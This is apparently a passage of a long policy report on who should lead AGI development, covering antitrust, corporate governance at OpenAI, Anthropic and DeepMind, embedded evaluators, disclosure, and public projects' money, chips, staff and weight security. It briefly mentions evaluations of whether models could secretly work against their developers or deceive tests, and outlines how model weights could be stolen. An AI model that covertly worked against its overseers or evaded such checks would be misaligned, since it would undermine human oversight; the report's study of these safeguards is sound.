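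Guidance from antitrust regulators would probably be enough for companies that want to warn one another about dangerous behaviour or compare safety tests. It would offer less protection to companies that agreed to delay their next models, since private plaintiffs could still sue and courts need not follow the guidance. An American waiver would not protect companies from antitrust law abroad. The EU's top antitrust official has said that competition reduces AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

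Letting the companies set the pace is risky because a few firms that agree on how fast to progress hold some of the power a merger would give them. They could use the agreement to protect their profits or exclude newcomers. A legislature could instead set the limit and leave the companies to share safety findings. The companies would then remain separate enough to expose one another's faults, and none could lawfully gain an advantage by moving faster than the limit allows.

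China is the remaining rival. Six of Anthropic's voluntary waits would together take slightly less time than the 93-day gap between the best American public model and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but six of the legal waits Amodei proposes would take longer. Chinese developers might slow down too if they depend on learning from American models, but nobody knows by how much. American companies can therefore coordinate a short delay within their present lead, but a delay of a year or more would probably need China's agreement.

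## Can a developer be held to its public promises?

Any agreement to slow down depends on the companies keeping it, and their record on pledges to pause is poor. Customers and lenders can sue a company that breaks its contract with them. A promise to act for humanity is harder to enforce, because nobody signed a contract on humanity's behalf. To enforce it, someone would need evidence that the company had broken the promise, and the power to dismiss its leaders or stop a training run. If the company resisted, that person would also need standing, the right to bring a case to court.

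### How companies bind themselves

When a nonprofit controls a company, the nonprofit's directors can inspect the company's records and replace its board. Through the board, they can dismiss executives or halt a training run. They owe their legal duty to the nonprofit's charitable purpose, not to investors. If they neglect that purpose, members of the public and most donors generally can't sue them. In the United States, state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing the duty, and they have many other charities to watch.

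A profit cap limits what investors can earn, so they have less reason to push for ever higher profits. OpenAI adopted one in 2019. A cap gives nobody the power to inspect the company, dismiss its leaders or stop its work, and the parties to the contract can loosen it by agreement. Press reports in 2023 described a plan to raise OpenAI's caps by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times an investor's stake would reach about 620 times after ten years. OpenAI eventually abolished the caps.

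The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh profit, a public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. But under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Judges also rarely overrule directors who were well informed and had no personal stake in the decision. The law therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but seldom forces them to.

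According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, company law pushes directors towards shareholders' financial interests, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic created the trust to counter this pressure. It gave five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, and eventually a majority.

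Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), lawyers who helped draft the trust's rules, describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and appoint their successors after consulting the chief executive and the directors. They get advance notice of certain major decisions and can ask for any information that reasonably serves the trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some, such as customers' confidential data. They have no stated power to halt a training run, so they would have to act through the directors.

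Anthropic and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can enforce the trust in court. The public has no such right, although the trust is meant to make the company weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders.

### What happened at OpenAI

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI wrote that its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that had good values and a concern for safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which projects qualified and when, and it is not publicly known to have used the clause.

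OpenAI's nonprofit board tested its power to dismiss the company's leaders on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave the public no details. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The staff also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

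One of the three, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the directors had trouble keeping track of the company they supervised. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors had full legal authority to remove him but could not make their decision last, because the employees could take their knowledge to a competitor and the directors had published nothing that might have persuaded them to stay.

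In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When the restructuring took effect in October 2025, it came with conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can order safeguards, including a halt to a model's release.
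- The committee's chair attends the company's board meetings as an observer but can't be a member of that board.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance of significant changes to its governance.

The rule on safety decisions is stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which lets directors weigh safety against profit. The attorneys general can go to court over the conditions, but the public still can't.

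The foundation can still replace the company's whole board, but nearly all of the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so the foundation's directors would largely have been supervising themselves. Even two outsiders would be a small minority. The safety committee's power over releases will remain in doubt until the committee publicly refuses to release a profitable model, and that power may not extend to training.

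### DeepMind's attempts to become independent

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders sought independent oversight and got Google to promise an ethics board. Google never announced who sat on it. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a separate agreement gave the board control over any AGI that DeepMind built. If the agreement existed, outsiders could not read it, so they could not tell whether Google was keeping to it.

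DeepMind's founders then spent years asking Google for a legal structure closer to a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company shouldn't control such powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

DeepMind's health division had a more open form of oversight. From 2016, a panel of unpaid public figures could examine its work and publish their findings, and they issued two critical annual reports. The panel closed after Google decided in 2018 to absorb the health team, a reorganisation the reviewers had no power over.

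Google also dropped a promise it had made directly to the public. Its 2018 principles ruled out building AI for weapons, and it removed that commitment in February 2025. Google had written the principles itself, and nobody outside the company had a right to keep them in force.

### Anthropic's trust after the stock-market filing

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic's trust is weaker than it looks. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. The rules do allow this. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, although the required majority grows over time. Anthropic defends the provision as a safeguard in case its experiment goes wrong.

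Anthropic gave more detail on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the trust can generally elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board. But the filing also provides for a single new share for a company owned by the seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This share carries no right to profits, but it carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

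| Holder | What they can vote on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| The co-founders' company | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, and the other directors | None |
| Employees, through a special class of share | A few limited matters | None from these shares |
| Public investors | General matters, with one vote per share, and the other directors | Yes |

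Even if every public investor voted together, the founders could outvote them. This makes investors less likely to force Anthropic to put profit first, but it moves much of the power to the people the board supervises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to largely run the company until enough of them leave.

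Suppose the trustees decided that a training run was too dangerous. They would first put their case to the directors. If the directors refused to act, the trustees could replace the directors they had appointed, and the new majority could order a halt or dismiss Amodei. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders could then ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. The employees could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. The trustees would therefore need evidence that convinced much of the staff.

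The filing also tells investors that their interests may not come first. Anthropic will count as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the stock exchange's rules on independent directors. An investor who wanted faster releases would have few ways to insist on them.

The founders' own plans may be a larger source of conflict. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business and expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own, but that any further slowdown must be industry-wide. Anthropic's later voluntary delays go slightly beyond that. Investors can sue over serious misstatements in a registration document, so the filing's cautious wording is better evidence of what Anthropic feels bound to do than an essay by its chief executive.

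### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators could at least make broken promises easier to detect. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, though METR needed their approval for what it disclosed. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research. Anthropic prepared changes, which METR also reviewed. Outside criticism can improve a company's account of its risks even when the critics have no power over the company.

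The terms of such reviews have varied. Anthropic could have vetoed a METR review of another part of its August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they kept all their conclusions.

Anthropic gave up its veto on 15 October, when it announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can still make METR's staff remove information in narrow categories that it has defined in advance, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic is also working, on more limited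 terms, with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, each with a defined task.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
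| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the employee-like access Altman promised in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He says Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI.

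Under one restriction, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what employees tell its assessors unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's warning about a hidden problem might therefore never reach the public. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the arrangement.

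### What METR found, and what the public could see

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving is the best test so far of what an evaluator can achieve. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold in its safety policy.

METR could read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in it was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

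The public statement was therefore technically defensible but understated how close Anthropic was to its threshold. The uncertainty in the measurement was far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. A company that measures its own progress and decides whether it has crossed its own limit can usually interpret the results in a way that favours continuing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that developers relax their thresholds too readily when a release is approaching. He accepts that they must sometimes revise a rule, since nobody would write strict rules that could never change, but he wants a much higher bar for revising one.

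The public can check little of METR's evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica notes. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, far more than the categories it announced in October would allow. Later reports will show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

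Anthropic's reason for withholding the full report is serious, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could intensify the race. But it applies less well to a legislature that could read the evidence in private. On 4 December Anthropic refused to give the full report to a committee of the British House of Commons. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to the committee that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The US Congress could issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) urges it to do so.

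Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank can't send its examiners away, and the agency they work for can remove its executives or order it to stop a dangerous practice. METR has neither that protection nor those powers. It is stronger in one respect, because it publishes its conclusions, while bank examiners' reports are usually confidential.

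*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic could withdraw its access, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. METR has still criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports. But an auditor that depends on its client's permission has a reason to keep its criticism mild, and readers who can't see the evidence can't tell whether it did.

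Evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

### Disclosure to everyone else

The public mostly has to rely on what companies choose to publish, and they have been publishing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, compute, models and effects on users. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the 2025 edition added indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose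 far more than most do, although IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model and so has fewer secrets to protect.

California has made some voluntary promises enforceable. Since January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about serious risks. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. A developer may also withdraw a promise by rewriting its framework, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

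### Whether a public body would be easier to restrain

A government that ran its own AGI project would also make promises, and so would an organisation that several governments set up. The table assumes that the national project belongs to a democracy and that the international one has inspectors and shared shutdown powers.

| Question | National project | International project |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the evidence? | The head of government, and any legislators, judges and inspectors whom the law lets in | Member governments and their inspectors |
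| Who can dismiss the leaders? | The head of government, whom voters or legislators can replace | The governing board, by whatever majority the treaty sets |
| Who can stop a training run? | The head of government, or the legislature by law or by cutting funds | The board, or the members who hold the shutdown switches |

A democratic state is easier to restrain than a company in several ways. Barkett (2026) points out in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that AI companies lack the formal democratic accountability that states have. Auditors can follow public money, and constitutional rights protect citizens from officials more than from private firms. Inspectors with a legal right of access would also not need the project's permission, whereas METR needs Anthropic's.

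Secrecy can undo most of these advantages. When Congress funded the atomic bomb, only a few members knew what the money was for. Secrecy can also block lawsuits. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the journalists, lawyers and campaigners suing couldn't prove that the government would intercept their messages. People who suspected a secret AGI project of spying on them could face the same problem. A government can also order a company to stop, but no outside authority can do that to a state project, which is checked only by the state's own courts, legislature and voters.

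In an international project, several governments would watch one another, so none could easily hide a broken promise from the rest. Ordinary people would have less power over the project, because they couldn't vote out its board, and international organisations usually have immunity in national courts. In 2010 United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, and in 2016 an appeals court confirmed that the UN's immunity barred their case. The treaty for an AGI project could waive immunity for serious harm and name a court to hear claims. Governments would be more likely to agree to this before the project had built anything they wanted to protect.

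## Who has the money, chips, staff and security

A public project may be easier to restrain than a company, but that matters only if the project could build AGI. To lead, an organization needs money, chips, researchers and a way to stop others from stealing the model. Companies have most of the money, chips and researchers in 2026. A government could easily match some of these but not others.

### Money

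From 2013 to 2024 the US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants, according to Stanford HAI. Private investors put 14 times as much, $285.9 billion, into American AI in 2025 alone. The federal total leaves out classified contracts and the pay of the government's own researchers, so the true gap is somewhat smaller. The government was not trying to build a frontier model with this money, most of which went into more than 22,000 grants. The median grant was $304,000, about enough for a small university team.

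European governments signed AI contracts worth about $3.7 billion over the same period, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom. Grants make up over three quarters of the American total, but Stanford HAI could not count them for Europe, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Anthropic alone has now promised to spend far more than either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. A week later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 2026. About half is due before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

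These commitments are debts to suppliers, and Anthropic has to earn or raise the money to pay them. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would come to $68 billion over a year, slightly less than the amount due. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Some of the contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity, so a fall in demand could leave it in serious trouble. A government can get through a bad year more easily by taxing and borrowing.

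Two earlier American projects suggest how much a government might spend if it wanted to. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme at 0.4% of GDP in their most expensive years. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) calculates that this share was worth about $122 billion in mid-2025. It would now be worth about $130 billion, assuming the economy has grown at the 6.2% annual rate in current dollars that the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives for the latest quarter. Berg and Ho use 0.8% for the Apollo years because they count all of NASA's spending, and that share would now be worth about $260 billion.

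The two projects differ more as shares of federal spending. The Manhattan Project took 1% at its peak and Apollo took 2.2%. At current federal spending of around $7 trillion a year, those shares would be $70 billion and about $155 billion.

A national project with a budget of $130 billion a year would have 22 times what the government spent on AI contracts and grants in 2024, and more than twice the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. That would put the project level with the largest developers, but it would not outspend the whole industry, whose capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

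An international project could raise more. The eight countries that MacAskill wants as America's co-founders have a combined GDP of roughly $20 trillion, so if each gave 0.4% of its GDP, they would add about $80 billion a year. Universities and nonprofits have no comparable funding. They already lack the compute to replicate frontier models, and would need a government or a very rich donor to pay for almost everything.

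### Chips

According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone has around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, so a project doesn't have to own a data centre to reach the frontier.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts different chips into H100-equivalents so they can be compared. It divides a chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The table uses this unit for the five developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and for some public plans. The figures for the plans are rough conversions from the chips' published specifications.

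| User or plan | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | In use, December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | In use, December 2025 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | In use, December 2025 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | In use, December 2025 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | In use, December 2025 |
| Solstice and Equinox, first design | About 0.28 million | Announced in October 2025 |
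| Solstice, later design | About 0.8 million | Described in May 2026 |
| One European gigafactory | About 0.25 million | Planned |
| One year of spending at 0.4% of US GDP | 2.3 to 3 million | Hypothetical |

Solstice and Equinox are the largest machines linked to the Genesis Mission. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes plans to put 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Solstice and 10,000 in Equinox. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives their combined speed as 2,200 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second) using very low-precision arithmetic. At 8 bits, they would run at about a quarter of that speed, which works out to 275,000 H100-equivalents. In May the trade site gentic.news reported that Solstice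 would use a newer chip and reach 5,000 exaflops, which would roughly triple Solstice's size in the table.

Even the larger Solstice would have less than half the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and many scientists would share it. The AI gigafactories that the European Commission proposed in 2025 would each have about 100,000 advanced chips. If these were Blackwell chips, it would take seven sites to match OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had quadrupled in each of the two previous years, so public machines that take years to plan could be far behind by the time they open.

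The last row of the table comes from Berg and Ho's assumptions, which imply a price of about $45,000 for one H100's worth of computing power and leave a fifth of the budget for costs other than hardware:

$130 billion × 0.8 ÷ $45,000 ≈ 2.3 million

If chips also give 30% more computing power per dollar each year, the total would be about 3 million. A government that spent at the Manhattan Project's rate could therefore buy more compute in a year than any of the five developers used in December 2025.

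A government would also have to find sellers of computing power. Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. The rest did other work, such as choosing advertisements for Google and Meta or running smaller companies' models. A government could outbid some of those users, but this may get harder because Epoch AI expects that the leading developers could take a much larger share within a few years.

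China's government has supported more large AI computing clusters than any other, with 85 by 2025, compared with 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America, according to Stanford HAI. These counts don't show the size of the clusters.

### What a state can build, rent or take

Building is the slowest route, since power plants of more than 3 gigawatts take around five years to build, according to an estimate cited by Berg and Ho. They think a determined government could go faster, and that a national project could finish a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027. The project would pool about 27 million H100-equivalents, which would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, compared with New York City's average of 5.7. Berg and Ho were working out what was physically possible, not forecasting, and no such project had begun by December 2026.

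The state could get computing power more quickly by renting it. The Department of Energy already does this under its agreement for Solstice, which also gave it immediate access to Oracle's computers. The state could use priority orders to move ahead of other customers, but it would still pay the market price.

Seizure would give the government the most compute at once, if Congress allowed it. Together, the five developers used 3.5 times as much compute in December 2025 as OpenAI alone. But roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running its products for about a billion users, and the government would have to cut those users off to use all of OpenAI's compute for research.

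| Resource | Build | Contract | Requisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Takes years, mainly because of power and chip supply | Quick if cloud companies can free up capacity | Quick once lawful, but existing users lose service |
| Researchers | Universities need years to train them | A company or laboratory operator can employ them | Impossible, because they can resign |
| Model weights | Requires everything else first | A licence, on terms the developer accepts | A copy that is soon out of date |

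### Staff

The main US civil service pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while Meta has offered leading researchers tens of millions. A project with $130 billion could compete, since paying 1,000 researchers $10 million each would cost $10 billion, or 8% of its budget. The obstacle is political, because legislators would have to defend paying them 25 times the president's salary. The contractors that run most national laboratories, such as the University of Chicago's company at Argonne, have more freedom to set pay.

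Citizenship is a harder problem, because US federal agencies can generally hire only citizens for civil service jobs, and only citizens can hold a full security clearance. Many of the best researchers in the United States came from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become citizens, but a project that required clearances would still exclude many people who work at the frontier today.

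The US government has waived such rules before. It let Enrico Fermi work on the atomic bomb even though he was legally an enemy alien until October 1942. He was still an Italian citizen that December, when his team started the first nuclear reactor, and Italy and the United States were still at war.

An American project could also rely less on researchers moving from abroad. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year, though the country still has more of them than any other. An international project could hire people where they already live, such as in Switzerland and Singapore, which have the most AI researchers per person.

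Nobody knows how many researchers would stay if their work moved into a government project. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. But in 2026 Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the National Security Agency. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most of the staff were ready to follow him to Microsoft. This suggests that many researchers care more about their colleagues, leaders and pay than about who owns the laboratory. A government would probably keep more people if it hired a whole team with its managers than if it recruited researchers individually.

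### Security

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a playing card. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection that carries a gigabit a second. If the data centre's only link to the outside carried a megabit a second, copying would take about 93 days, which would give guards time to notice. A company that sells a model to millions of people needs a much faster connection, but it could use a slow one for models that only its own staff use.

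Slow network connections prevent only some thefts of a model's weights. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware before delivery. To defend against a capable state, a developer would have to keep very few copies of the weights, vet everyone who can reach them, require two people to approve access, encrypt the weights even while chips are using them, and pay skilled outsiders to attempt a theft. It would also need warnings about foreign spies that usually only an intelligence service can give.

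Companies have some security disadvantages. Those that rent compute keep their weights on other firms' machines, often at several sites. Companies also can't screen staff as intrusively as a government can. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury later convicted him.

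National laboratories that work on weapons have guards, cleared staff and networks with no outside connection, but their security record is mixed. Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos, and in 2020 Russian hackers got into business networks at the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, although officials said the classified systems were safe. Some national laboratories are not built for secrecy. Argonne plans to connect Solstice to the Department of Energy's network of scientific instruments, which suits open research but would be poor security for a frontier model.

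The most worrying case for multinational bodies is Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded to enrich uranium. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at one of its Dutch subcontractors, took home centrifuge designs that Pakistan then used in its nuclear weapons programme. The three governments had a treaty on protecting the technology, but it leaked through a supplier in one country.

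These cases don't show how often each kind of organization fails, because the most successful thefts may never become public. But they suggest that a classified government site is the best place to start, and that the site matters more than who owns the project. A company could train its models at such a site under contract, and so could an international project if its members trusted the host.

### What present holdings prove

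People who want companies to lead AGI development can point out that companies have the chips, the staff and the customers who pay for both, and that nobody else has built a frontier model. Opponents reply that companies are ahead only because they had more money to spend on it, that governments chose to spend little on frontier AI, and that a public project with the same budget could rent the same chips.

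xAI, now SpaceXAI, supports the opponents' case. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and it built its first large data centre in just over four months and had a frontier model, Grok 4, within about two years. A newcomer with enough money could therefore catch up. Meta is better evidence for the companies' side. It used nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025 and paid its researchers extremely well, yet a year later it is not among the three leaders. Berg and Ho note that larger training runs need a series of smaller experiments first, and that GPT-4.5 took OpenAI more time and work than it expected. A government would need longer to acquire that experience than to rent chips.

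Who holds these resources today matters more if AGI arrives soon. If it is ten years away, today's holdings are weak evidence about who could lead, because a government would have time to build a team and learn from its own mistakes. If it is two years away, a public project starting from nothing would probably still be catching up, and a government that wanted to lead would have to work through an existing developer.
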